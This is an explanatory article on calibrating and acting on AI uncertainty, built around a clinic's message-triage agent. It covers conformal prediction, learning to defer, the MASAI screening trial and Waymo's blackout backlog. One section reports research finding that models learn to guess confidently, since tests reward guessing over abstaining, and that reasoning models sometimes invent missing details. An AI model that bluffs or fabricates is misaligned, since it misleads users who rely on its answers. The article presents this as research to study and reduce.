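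A bigger weakness is that semantic entropy detects only errors that vary between samples. Farquhar and colleagues designed it to detect confabulations, their term for wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random numbers used in sampling. Suppose the clinic has just changed the notice it requires for cancellations from 24 hours to 48, and the agent's instructions still give the old figure. All ten answers will be "24 hours", so they form one group and the entropy is 0, even though they are wrong. Sampling a hundred answers wouldn't help, since they would all rely on the same outdated instructions. *An Information–Theoretic Model of Abduction for Detecting Hallucinations in Explanations* makes a similar point about explanations, which can have low entropy and still be invalid. Detecting consistent errors requires a check from outside the model, such as looking up the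 current policy.

### Results on recent models

Farquhar and colleagues used models from 2023, mostly answering one question at a time. Bouchard and Chauhan (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, tested similar methods on agents that use tools over several turns. They ran five models on 478 tasks, which included simulated customer service for an airline, a telecom company and a shop. For methods based on agreement, they ran each task three more times and compared the runs. The agreement scores rest on the same idea as semantic entropy, which Bouchard and Chauhan didn't test.

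| Source of the confidence score | Extra work per task | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | None | 0.628 |
| The model's assessment of its own run | One model call | 0.691 |
| Agreement between the actions taken | Three more runs | 0.705 |
| Agreement between the final messages | Three more runs and a comparison model | 0.603 |
| Agreement between the outcomes, judged by another model | Three more runs and three model calls | 0.686 |

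These averages overstate how well the methods with several variants perform, because Bouchard and Chauhan took the best variant for each model and set of tasks after seeing the results. Token probabilities had by far the most variants and still reached only 0.628. A developer has to pick a variant in advance, and the choice can change the result substantially. For one model on the telecom tasks, changing how the per-turn scores were combined moved the AUROC from 0.725 to 0.228, which means that failed runs usually had higher confidence scores than successful ones.

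Self-assessment looks the most efficient, since it needs only one more call. Using the "True" token, it scored between 0.75 and 0.85 on one of the four task sets. On the airline tasks, the same method scored between 0.23 and 0.66, depending on the model. Most of these differences have wide margins of error, typically about ±0.10, and the airline set has only 50 tasks.

Judged agreement had one of the highest results, 0.868, and one of the lowest, 0.342. The low result came from a model that completed only 11% of its tasks, so the judge was mostly comparing failed runs with each other. This resembles the problem of consistent errors, because agreement between runs is evidence of success only if the model usually succeeds.

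None of the five was a leading model, and a stronger model isn't necessarily better calibrated. Lin and colleagues gave 300 multi-step questions to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and to Qwen2.5-32B, a smaller open model. Gemini answered more of them correctly, 71.7% against 65.7%, but its stated confidence was less well calibrated, with a calibration error of 0.248 against 0.125. It was overconfident at every step. Its confidence still ranked successful runs above failed ones better than chance, so recalibration might make its scores usable. A clinic shouldn't rely on any of these scores until it has tested them on its own tasks and with its own model.

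### Conformal prediction

The methods so far attach a number to one answer. Conformal prediction, which Vovk and colleagues set out in 2005, produces a prediction set, a list of possible answers that contains the correct one at a chosen rate. A system can show this list to a person, or a robot can ask for help when its list contains more than one plan.

Suppose the clinic also has a model that sends each message to one of five teams: reception, billing, pharmacy, nurses or doctors. The clinic wants a list that includes the right team 90% of the time.

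1. It holds out 99 messages that staff have already sent to the right team and that played no part in training.
2. It gives each of them a score of 1 minus the probability the model gave to the correct team. A message for which the model gave the right team 95% scores 0.05, and one for which it gave the right team 10% scores 0.90.
3. It sorts the scores and takes the 90th smallest as the cutoff. In general, with $n$ cases and a permitted miss rate of $\alpha$, the position is $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up. Here that is $100 \times 0.9 = 90$.
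4. For a new message, it scores all five teams in the same way and keeps every team at or below the cutoff.

Suppose the cutoff is 0.8, so a team stays on the list if its probability is at least 0.2. A patient writes that the pharmacy charged her twice for an inhaler and that the refill won't go through. The model gives billing 0.46, pharmacy 0.41, reception 0.08, nurses 0.04 and doctors 0.01, so the list is billing and pharmacy.

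The guarantee is

$$P(\text{correct answer is in the set}) \geq 1-\alpha$$

and the proof is short. Put the new message's score, calculated for its correct team, together with the other 99. If nothing distinguishes the new message from the old ones, its score is equally likely to be the smallest, the second smallest and so on up to the 100th. It has a 90% chance of being among the smallest 90, and in that case it is within the cutoff and the correct team is on the list.

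This argument holds even if the model is bad or uncalibrated. A bad model gives low probabilities to the correct teams, which raises the cutoff and makes the lists longer. If most lists contained four of the five teams, the guarantee would still hold, but the lists would be useless.

The argument requires the cases to be exchangeable, which means that every order of the 100 messages is equally likely. Messages chosen at random from the same few weeks meet this requirement. Messages held out in summer are not exchangeable with those that arrive during a flu outbreak, and the same is true of messages from before and after the clinic moved prescription questions from the nurses to the pharmacy. In either case the guarantee no longer applies, and the clinic couldn't tell from the lists alone.

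Even when the assumption holds, the 90% is an average over all the sets of 99 messages the clinic might have drawn. The true rate varies from set to set with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, so a clinic could easily end up at 87% or 93%. Holding out 999 messages cuts the standard deviation to about 1 point.

The rate is also an average over patients. Suppose 10% of the clinic's patients write in a second language and the model handles their messages less well. The lists could include the right team for 93% of the other patients and only 63% of these:

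$$0.9 \times 0.93 + 0.1 \times 0.63 = 0.90$$

The guarantee holds even though the lists for more than a third of these patients' messages omit the correct team. The results can be even worse for a rarer group. Only 5% of messages are urgent, so if the clinic applied the method to the labels "urgent" and "routine", it could include the correct label for 95% of the routine messages and none of the urgent ones and still reach 90% overall.

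The usual fix is to compute a separate cutoff for each group from held-out cases of that group, but small groups may have too few cases. A sample of 99 messages contains about 5 urgent ones. Under the rule, the cutoff would be the 6th smallest of their 5 scores, which doesn't exist, so the method has to keep every label. A 90% target requires at least 9 urgent messages, and a 99% target requires at least 99. The clinic receives 50 urgent messages a day and could collect these quickly, but a clinic with only a few dozen patients in some group might wait a long time. A clinic also has to identify the group in advance.

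A clinic that acts automatically whenever the list has a single entry can also get more errors in those cases than it intended. Suppose 20% of the lists have two entries and always include the right team. The single-entry lists then need to be right only 87.5% of the time to reach 90% overall, since $0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.875 = 0.9$. The system would then be wrong in 12.5% of the cases it handles alone, not the 10% the clinic thought it had chosen.

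### Uncertainty over many steps

An agent that cancels an appointment has to identify the patient, find the booking, cancel it, offer the slot to someone else and send a confirmation. If each of these five steps succeeds 95% of the time and failures are independent, the whole task succeeds about 77% of the time ($0.95^5 \approx 0.77$). A task with twenty such steps succeeds about 36% of the time.

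Slight overconfidence at each step can produce a large error in an agent's estimate of whether the whole task will succeed. Suppose an agent states 95% confidence at every step but is right 90% of the time, a calibration error of only 0.05. Over ten steps, multiplying the stated figures gives a 60% chance of success, while the true success rate is 35%. Lin and colleagues saw this happen when models answered chains of four unrelated questions. Calibration errors rose from 0.16–0.20 on single answers to 0.36–0.53 on whole chains.

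Perfect calibration at each step wouldn't be enough either, because steps are rarely independent. Lin and colleagues show this with a coin. Imagine two steps that both succeed if the same coin lands heads. Each succeeds half the time, so a stated confidence of 50% is perfectly calibrated, and the product is 25%. In fact both succeed half the time. If one step succeeds on heads and the other on tails, they never both succeed, and the product is still 25%. For two steps with success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, the exact formula is

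$$P(\text{both succeed}) = p_1 p_2 + \rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_2, \qquad \sigma_i = \sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between their outcomes and $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of each outcome, counted as 1 for success and 0 for failure. If the agent finds the right booking 90% of the time and sends a correct confirmation 90% of the time, independence gives 81%. With a correlation of 0.5, which is plausible because a wrong booking leads to a wrong confirmation, the figure is 85.5%.

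Multiplication does work with the right numbers. If $\lambda_t$ is the chance that step $t$ fails given that every earlier step succeeded, the chance that the run succeeds is

$$R = (1-\lambda_1)(1-\lambda_2)\cdots(1-\lambda_T)$$

These conditional rates are hard to estimate for late steps. If 5% of the surviving runs fail at each step, only about 77 of 1,000 test runs get through 50 steps without a failure, which leaves little data on later steps.

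Lin and colleagues measured this effect by running agents on ALFWorld, a simulated household where tasks can take up to 50 steps. They counted a step as correct if it left the agent no further from its goal. For the model Qwen3.5-9B, multiplying the success rates of the first 20 steps gave a 49.0% chance that all of them were correct, while the true figure was 62.2%. Over 50 steps, the product was 13.9% and the true figure was 27.4%. The product was too low here because the steps were dependent, whereas overconfidence had made it too high in the chains of questions. A developer can't assume that the two effects cancel out.

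At every step, the agents also estimated how likely the whole task was to succeed. Qwen3.5-9B's estimates were on average 12 points too low over the first ten steps and 42 points too high over the last ten. Its confidence in the individual steps was too low throughout, even late in a run, when it was badly overconfident about the outcome. When it made its first mistake in a run, its confidence in that action averaged 86%. Only 10% of the runs with a mistake succeeded.

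The number of steps taken in a run predicted success better than the model's stated confidence did. Failed runs tend to continue until they reach the step limit, so a model that used only the step count had an AUROC of 0.755, compared with 0.533 for Qwen's stated confidence. Stated confidence from Llama-3.1-8B, an older model, scored 0.293, meaning that higher confidence went with failure. Recalibration brought Llama's calibration error below 0.001 but raised its AUROC only to 0.498, about chance, because it replaced every estimate with roughly the average success rate. Step count was much less informative on the earlier set of 300 questions, which rarely took more than a few steps, so this baseline won't work everywhere. But counting steps takes so little computation that any confidence score should have to outperform it.

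Averaging calibration over a whole run hides how it changes between early and late steps. On those 300 questions, Qwen2.5-32B was about 10 points underconfident at early steps and 29 points overconfident at late ones. A single correction fitted to all steps reduced its overall calibration error from 0.125 to 0.028 but barely reduced the error at late steps. Lin and colleagues recommend measuring calibration separately at each stage of a run, including whether confidence is too high or too low.

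Several recent methods try to estimate the uncertainty of a run without assuming that its steps are independent. SAUP, from Zhao and colleagues (2025), gives more weight to uncertainty at steps that matter more in context. UProp, from Duan and colleagues (2025), samples alternative paths and, as Zhang and colleagues describe it, separates the current step's own uncertainty from the uncertainty carried over from earlier steps. In the clinic's case, the last step of a cancellation could look certain even though an earlier step left doubt about which booking the patient meant.

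The evidence for these methods is thin. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* credits SAUP with improving AUROC by up to 20% over scores from the final step alone. But when Bouchard and Chauhan adapted SAUP to their customer service tasks, the best version averaged an AUROC of 0.434, worse than guessing or using the last turn's score. They call their version a control inspired by SAUP rather than a reproduction, because their data lacked some of the inputs SAUP needs. Both SAUP and UProp also require token probabilities, repeated sampling or labelled runs, so many developers can't use them.

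*Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) collects signals from the whole run and fits a simple model that turns them into one calibrated probability of success. The method needs runs with known outcomes. It leaves unexplained how uncertainty spreads, so its estimate doesn't depend on getting that explanation right. The paper doesn't compare the method directly with SAUP or UProp because neither had public code. Developers with no labelled runs can add the agent's stated confidence, and its reasons, to the record that it reads at the next step, which requires no extra model calls. But given how confident Qwen3.5-9B was at its first mistakes, the record may well pass unjustified confidence on to later steps.

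Many agents can recover from a mistake, which none of the multiplication above allows for. Tran-Truong and Le (2026) model a run as movement between a few states that ends in success or failure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent on track has a 20% chance at each step of finishing successfully, a 10% chance of going off track and a 70% chance of staying on track. Off track, it has a 10% chance of getting back, a 20% chance of failing for good and a 70% chance of staying lost. If $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the chances of eventual success from the two states, then

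$$r_1 = 0.2 + 0.7\,r_1 + 0.1\,r_2, \qquad r_2 = 0.1\,r_1 + 0.7\,r_2$$

which gives $r_1 = 75\%$ and $r_2 = 25\%$. The developer needs to estimate only a handful of rates, so this works with far fewer test runs than tracking every step separately. It stands or falls with the choice of states, and somebody still has to detect which state the agent is in.

Conformal prediction also has difficulty with long runs. Each step depends on the ones before it, so the steps aren't exchangeable. Even if every step has a valid 90% guarantee, the miss rates may add up. Over ten steps, the only safe bound on the chance of at least one miss is $10 \times 10\% = 100\%$, which guarantees nothing. A clinic that wanted 90% over ten steps would need 99% at each, which would make its lists of options longer. Kotte (2026) instead sets the cutoffs for all the stages of a fixed pipeline together, so that one guarantee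 covers the whole pipeline.

Timing may be the most awkward problem for an agent that changes appointments. Bouchard and Chauhan computed their scores from finished runs, when a wrong cancellation would already have gone through. They also tried a version that could work during a run by keeping the conversation fixed and resampling only the next action. Its AUROC was at most 0.588 on the one model and 50 airline tasks used to test it.

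## When to decide, abstain or refer a case to a person

Even if an AI system's probabilities are perfectly calibrated, a clinic must still decide how the system should act on them. If a message has a 10% chance of being urgent, the system could alert a doctor, leave the message in the routine queue or ask a nurse to read it. The best option depends on how bad each mistake would be and how often the nurse is right.

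### The cost of each mistake

Suppose the clinic decides that missing an urgent message is 19 times as bad as alerting a doctor needlessly. Count a needless alert as 1 and a missed urgent message as 19, and let $p$ be the probability that a message is urgent. Leaving the message in the routine queue has an expected cost of $19p$, because it does harm only if the message is urgent. Alerting the doctor has an expected cost of $1-p$, because it wastes time only if the message is routine. The system should therefore alert the doctor when

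$$19p > 1-p \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{1}{20} = 0.05$$

The calculation can also be run backwards, to find from a threshold how serious each error is assumed to be relative to the other. A clinic that uses a threshold of 0.5 is treating a missed emergency as no worse than a needless alert, even if nobody there has thought about it.

Nobody can justify the number 19 precisely. It is an average over all urgent messages, and for many of them a day's delay would do little harm. Doubling it to 38 would lower the threshold to about 0.026. Staff who disagree about the number could read some past messages that scored between 0.026 and 0.05 and judge whether a doctor should have seen them straight away.

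### Referring a message to a nurse

Now suppose a nurse can read a doubtful message at a cost of 0.4, and that she always judges it correctly. Referral is cheaper than the routine queue when $0.4 < 19p$, and cheaper than an alert when $0.4 < 1-p$. The system should refer the message when

$$\frac{0.4}{19} \approx 0.021 < p < 0.60$$

Referral would have caught the message about crushing chest pain, which the classifier scored 0.04. A single threshold of 0.05 would leave the message in the routine queue, but with referral a nurse reads it and calls the patient. This helps even though the classifier is no better at recognising heart attacks, because a missed emergency is so harmful that even a 4% chance justifies having a nurse read the message.

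Chow (1957) used the same decision-theoretic reasoning for machines that recognise printed characters, with separate weights for each type of error, for rejecting a character and for recognising it correctly. Chow's rule is usually stated for the simpler case in which every error has a loss of 1 and a rejection has a loss of $c$. The machine should then reject a case if the probability of its most likely label is below $1-c$. With two labels, this means rejecting every case whose probability lies between $c$ and $1-c$ (*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, 2020), so if $c=0.2$, the machine rejects cases between 0.2 and 0.8. The clinic's band is lopsided because one of its errors is much worse than the other.

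*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the probability estimates contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each category. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) describes another approach, which chooses the two thresholds that give the lowest total cost. A clinic could do this by trying different pairs on past messages with known labels, so its scores would only have to rank messages well. It would still have to know the costs. The same paper points out that these are usually unknown, and suggests limiting the share of cases the system may reject instead. A clinic might find that easier, since it knows how many messages its nurses can read in a day.

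### When the nurse makes mistakes

Nurses miss things too. Suppose the nurse overlooks one urgent message in ten and never raises a false alarm. A referral now costs 0.4 for her time plus a 10% chance of missing the message if it is urgent, or $0.4 + 1.9p$ in total. It is cheaper than the routine queue when $19p > 0.4 + 1.9p$, and cheaper than an alert when $1-p > 0.4 + 1.9p$. The band becomes

$$\frac{0.4}{17.1} \approx 0.023 < p < \frac{0.6}{2.9} \approx 0.21$$

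The lower end of the referral range hardly moves, because a nurse who catches nine in ten urgent messages is far better than no reader. The upper end falls from 0.60 to 0.21. For a message with a 50% chance of being urgent, an alert has an expected loss of 0.5. A referral has an expected loss of 1.35, mostly because the nurse might wrongly clear the message. On these figures, the message about the blood pressure of 185 over 122, which scored 0.5, should go straight to the doctor, even though it seems like an ideal case for a second opinion.

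The effect on a whole day's messages depends on how the scores are spread. Suppose the clinic has calibrated its classifier and the 1,000 messages fall into five groups.

| Probability of urgency | Messages | Urgent | No nurse | Perfect nurse | Nurse who misses one in ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 600 | 3 | Queue | Queue | Queue |
| 0.04 | 250 | 10 | Queue | Nurse | Nurse |
| 0.10 | 100 | 10 | Doctor | Nurse | Nurse |
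| 0.40 | 30 | 12 | Doctor | Nurse | Doctor |
| 0.75 | 20 | 15 | Doctor | Doctor | Doctor |
| **Total cost** | | | **360** | **214** | **258** |

Referral is worthwhile even with the imperfect nurse. But if the clinic set the band as if she were perfect, the cost would be 275 instead of 258. The difference comes entirely from the 30 messages in the fourth group, which should not have been referred to her.

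Researchers describe a system that passes on some of its cases with two numbers:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{cases the system decides}}{\text{all cases}}, \qquad \text{selective risk} = \frac{\text{errors in those cases}}{\text{cases the system decides}}$$

With the band for a perfect nurse, the system decides 620 messages and gets 8 wrong, so its coverage is 62% and its selective risk is 1.3%. With the narrower band, it decides 650 and gets 26 wrong, so its coverage is 65% and its selective risk is 4.0%. Selective risk normally falls as coverage falls. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) derives this relationship for the best possible system and shows that the error rate can be calculated from how the rejection rate changes with the threshold. If a system's confidence ranks cases no better than chance, lowering coverage doesn't reduce selective risk, because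 the system refers right answers at the same rate as wrong ones.

Selective risk can mislead a clinic, though, because it leaves out the nurse's errors and counts a needless alert the same as a missed emergency. By selective risk alone, the wider band looks three times better, even though it does worse overall with the real nurse.

### Learning to defer

A single miss rate for the nurse is still too simple, because she will be better at judging some messages than others. Suppose two messages each have a 10% chance of being urgent. One describes a spreading rash, and the nurse misses only 2% of urgent cases like it. The other mentions a new combination of drugs, and she misses 60% of urgent cases like that. The expected loss from referral is $0.4 + 19 \times 0.02 \times 0.1 \approx 0.44$ for the rash message and $0.4 + 19 \times 0.6 \times 0.1 = 1.54$ for the drug message. The expected loss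 from an alert is 0.9 for either message. The nurse should therefore read the rash message and the doctor should read the drug message, even though the classifier gave both the same score.

Learning to defer is a way of training a system to make this distinction. Developers train the model's labels and its choice of when to refer together, to minimise the cost of the whole arrangement:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(1-r(x))\,\ell(h(x),y) + r(x)\,(c+\ell(m,y))\big]$$

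Here $h(x)$ is the model's label for message $x$, $m$ is the nurse's label, $y$ is the true label, $\ell$ is the loss from an error and $c$ is the cost of the nurse's time. The value of $r(x)$ is 1 if the system refers the message and 0 if it doesn't. The total loss includes the model's errors on the messages the system keeps and the nurse's errors on those it refers. The model can therefore do poorly on messages that the nurse handles well and specialize in the rest.

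This expression is hard to minimise directly in training because $r(x)$ jumps between 0 and 1. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, replace it with a smoother one that extends the usual loss for training classifiers. Their method treats "refer" as an extra option alongside the labels. For each training message, the loss falls when the model gives more probability to the correct label, and also when it gives more to "refer" if the expert got that message right. They prove that the replacement is consistent: with enough data and a flexible enough model, minimising it leads to the best rule for the original problem.

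According to its subtitle, an earlier paper, *Predict Responsibly* (2017), is about improving fairness as well as accuracy. The choice of which cases to refer can affect both. If the clinic's classifier has lower confidence on messages from patients who write in a second language, a rule based only on confidence will send more of those messages to the nurse. Whether this helps or harms the patients depends on whether she interprets their messages more accurately than the classifier does.

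The method needs examples for which the clinic knows both the nurse's decision and the right answer. If nurses read only the messages that the system already refers to them, the clinic will have no record of how well they would have judged the others. The records also go out of date when an experienced nurse leaves. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) addresses the case where the experts change while the system is in use. For a small clinic, measuring nurses' miss rates for a few broad types of message may be more realistic than training a model on their decisions.

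### Why language models guess

Developers can apply a threshold to a classifier's score outside the model. But when the clinic's agent responds to a patient's question, the language model itself usually determines whether it produces an answer or "I don't know", and its training affects which it produces.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models learn to guess because of how they are usually tested. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, while abstaining earns none. Kalai and his colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for his birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

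Suppose two models both answer 70 out of 100 questions correctly. On the other 30, one abstains, while the other guesses and is right a fifth of the time. The second model ranks higher, with a score of 76 against 70, even though it made 24 errors and the first made none. Developers who train and select models by such scores will tend to end up with models that guess. Kalai and colleagues, three of whom work at OpenAI, examined ten well-known tests and found that nine graded answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth gave partial credit, but under its grading guide a passable answer with invented facts could still score higher than "I don't know".

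They propose stating a confidence target $t$ in the instructions. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points. If the model's chance of being right is $p$, answering earns on average

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is above zero exactly when $p > t$. The penalty is 1 for a target of 0.5, 3 for 0.75 and 9 for 0.9. (The paper prints 2 for 0.75, which seems to be a slip.) At 0.75, the cautious model in the example still scores 70, and the one that guesses drops to $76 - 72 = 4$.

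The clinic's costs fit this scheme, with alerting the doctor equivalent to answering "I don't know". A penalty of 19 corresponds to a target of 0.95, and a classifier that alerts the doctor whenever the chance of urgency exceeds 0.05 leaves a message in the queue only if the chance that it is routine is at least 0.95.

Kalai and colleagues want the penalty added to the main tests that developers already compete on, because a separate honesty test would have little influence alongside all the others that reward guessing. They also want the target stated openly, so that one model can do well at every target by answering more cautiously as the target rises. They accept that the penalty should ideally reflect real harm, but consider this impractical for general tests because the harm varies between uses. A clinic is testing for one use, so it can choose its own penalty.

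The argument about incentives is convincing, but it doesn't show that a model will follow a stated target. A model can do that only if it can estimate reasonably well how likely it is to be right. The scheme also treats all wrong answers as equally bad, and it doesn't cover cases where the right answer depends on something the user left out, such as when a patient with two appointments writes "Please cancel".

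### How well models abstain

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on 20 sets of questions, including more than 35,000 questions that a model shouldn't answer outright. Some had no known answer, some rested on a false premise, and others lacked a necessary detail. In one example, a dog's owner asks how much prednisone to give at 5 mg per kilogram but doesn't mention the dog's weight. A model could pass by saying it didn't know, pointing out the problem or asking for the weight.

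Additional cases were maths and science problems with everything before the final question deleted. A second language model classified each response as abstaining or not, and agreed with human annotators on 88% of a sample.

Some models abstained almost every time on a set of questions with no known answer, but almost never on MediQ, a set of medical questions. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones, and training models to reason made them worse. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from, and found that the reasoning models abstained 24% less on average, even on maths and science. The reasoning models often expressed doubt in their reasoning but not in their final answer, and some made up the missing information.

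This fits Kalai and colleagues' account, since reasoning training often rewards models for reaching an answer that a program can check. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect the same cause. In one series of models whose developers had published every stage of training, abstention improved during the earlier stages for most types of question, then fell after the stage that rewarded checkable answers.

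*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models have some internal representation of whether a problem can be solved, but fail to abstain when it can't. Goloburda and colleagues found much the same failure in models without reasoning training.

All these results come from models that newer ones have replaced. The main comparison in *AbstentionBench* used GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the two reasoning models were fairly small open ones. Giving o1 more time to reason had mixed effects. Current models may abstain more or less often, so a clinic should test the model it uses. It could copy the method by taking real patient questions, deleting an important detail, such as a child's weight or the name of a drug, and counting how often the agent flags the omission.

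Instructions can help in the meantime. Kirichenko and colleagues wrote a prompt describing when a model shouldn't answer. With this prompt, both ordinary and reasoning models abstained more often, without a large rise in needless abstentions. The researchers doubt that a prompt can fix the underlying weakness. The clinic would be safer with a fixed rule that the agent may not answer questions about doses until the record contains the patient's weight.

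### One reader or two

The best evidence that a risk score can direct people's attention comes from breast cancer screening. In Sweden two radiologists normally read every mammogram, although radiologists are scarce and nearly all the women screened are healthy. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested whether an AI system could decide which mammograms needed a second reader.

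*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, describes a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to reading with AI support between April 2021 and December 2022. In the AI group, the system gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the score, and for scores of 8 and above the system also marked suspicious areas. In 0.8% of cases the system failed to produce a score, and the examination went through standard double reading.

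An early analysis of about 40,000 women in the AI group broke down the cancers that the radiologists found by risk score.

| Risk score | Readers | Examinations | Cancers found | Examinations per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | One | 30,464 | 6 | 5,077 |
| 8 to 9 | One | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | Two | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

About 7% of the examinations contained 85% of the cancers. A second reader would have had very little to find among the lowest scores.

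Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) report in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* that, over the whole trial, radiologists made 61,248 readings in the AI group and 109,692 in the standard group, or 44% fewer with AI. They found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without it, and the rate of false positives was about the same.

Finding more cancers doesn't prove that single reading is safe, because nobody knows at the time which cancers the radiologists have missed. Some appear later as interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next round, or within two years if there is no further round. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard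 group.

The ratio of the two rates is 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept up to 20% more interval cancers, a ratio of 1.20, in exchange for the lower workload. The upper end of the interval was just below that limit, so the AI procedure passed. The trial doesn't establish that AI support reduces interval cancers. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

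MASAI is strong evidence for a fairly modest use of AI. The AI system's score determined whether one or two radiologists read each examination, and only radiologists could clear a woman or call her back. Because at least one radiologist read every examination, the trial didn't test whether the AI system could safely clear those with the lowest scores alone. The trial also can't show how much of the benefit came from choosing the number of readers and how much came from marking suspicious areas.

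The radiologists all worked at one centre, most were experienced, and they used one AI system with one type of machine. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, adds that none of the trial's three main analyses measured deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm. Overdiagnosis is a concern because the AI group had more cancers at the earliest, non-invasive stage (68 against 45).

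### When everyone asks at once

Referring cases to a person works only if someone is available to answer. On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and switched off traffic lights on major roads. *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), Waymo's account of the event, reports that the company's driverless taxis crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day. The cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. So many cars asked at about the same time that a backlog built up, and the delays added to the congestion.

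Bloomberg's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes videos of cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. Waymo eventually paused the service, told its cars to pull over and brought them back to their depots in groups.

Waymo says it introduced the confirmation requests out of caution when it had just started operating, and that they had worked in smaller power cuts. It hasn't published the number of requests, how many people were answering them or how long the cars waited, so the figures in this example are invented. Suppose ten people each need 30 seconds to answer a request, so they can answer 20 a minute between them. On an ordinary day the cars send two a minute and get an immediate reply. If 300 cars send requests at once, the last one waits 15 minutes, possibly in the middle of a junction. Those 300 requests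 would add only about 10% to the day's total, so a company that planned staffing around daily averages would miss the danger.

The requests had a common cause. Operators usually staff a referral system on the assumption that doubtful cases arise more or less independently, but a power cut produces hundreds at once. Some Waymo cars were also blocking others, according to an analysis from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, so staff might have had to move particular cars first. That is hard to do if the system handles each car's request separately.

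Waymo's main remedy is to give its cars information about power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. This should shorten the queue, but it also removes some human checks when the roads are unusually chaotic. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how often the people answering requests overruled the cars, which Waymo hasn't disclosed. If they nearly always said yes, the requests added delay and very little safety. Another option is to let one answer cover many requests. A person who has confirmed that the lights are out across a district shouldn't have to confirm it again for every car, although somebody may still need to look at a junction where a police officer is directing traffic.

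The clinic could face the same problem in a flu outbreak. The referral cost of 0.4 is based on a nurse having time to read the message. If the nurses are so busy that each extra message costs 0.7, the referral band shrinks from 0.023–0.21 to 0.041–0.10. The chest pain message, with a score just under 0.04, would go back to the routine queue. The outbreak also raises the risk behind every score, so the old cut-offs are too high. A clinic that knows this can bring in more nurses, or at least keep its rule that a nurse reads every message mentioning chest pain.

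If the nurses still can't read everything, they should start with the messages whose probability of urgency is closest to 0.05. There, the routine queue and the doctor have the same expected loss, 0.95, and a nurse's opinion reduces it the most. Messages near 0.5 should already be with the doctor, even though they look more uncertain.

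## When to ask the user and when to hold back from an action

A nurse can judge whether a message is urgent, but only the patient knows what they want. Someone with an appointment on Tuesday who writes "I can't do Tuesday" may want to cancel it or keep it until the clinic offers another day. The clinic's agent could cancel the appointment, ask the patient, or leave the calendar unchanged.

### Acting, asking or doing nothing

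Horvitz's 1999 paper *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* analysed when a system should act, ask the user, or do nothing. A university course taught by Mutlu still presents this analysis as the foundational framework for systems that act on their own initiative. Horvitz's test system, LookOut, read each email that a user opened and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. It then did nothing, asked the user, or filled in an appointment for the user to check, depending on that probability and on the benefits and drawbacks of acting.

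The analysis starts with two options, acting and not acting. Let $p$ be the probability that the user wants the action, $B$ the benefit of acting when they want it, and $L$ the loss from acting when they don't, both compared with doing nothing. The expected value of each option is a straight line when plotted against $p$, and the lines cross at

$$p^* = \frac{L}{L+B}$$

The system should act when $p$ is above this threshold. Suppose cancelling the appointment is worth 1 if the patient wants it cancelled and −4 if not, because they would lose a slot they may have waited weeks for. Doing nothing is worth 0. The threshold is then $4/5 = 0.8$.

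Asking adds a third line. Suppose reading and answering a text message is a 0.2 loss for the patient. Asking is then worth 0.8 when they want to cancel, because the agent cancels after they reply, and −0.2 when they don't.

| Option | Patient wants to cancel | Patient doesn't | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel | 1 | −4 | $5p-4$ |
| Ask | 0.8 | −0.2 | $p-0.2$ |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

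Asking is better than doing nothing when $p$ is above 0.2. Cancelling is better than asking when $5p-4 > p-0.2$, which means $p > 0.95$. The option to ask therefore raises the threshold for cancelling from 0.8 to 0.95. At $p=0.9$, cancelling straight away is still better than doing nothing, with an expected value of 0.5, but asking has an expected value of 0.7.

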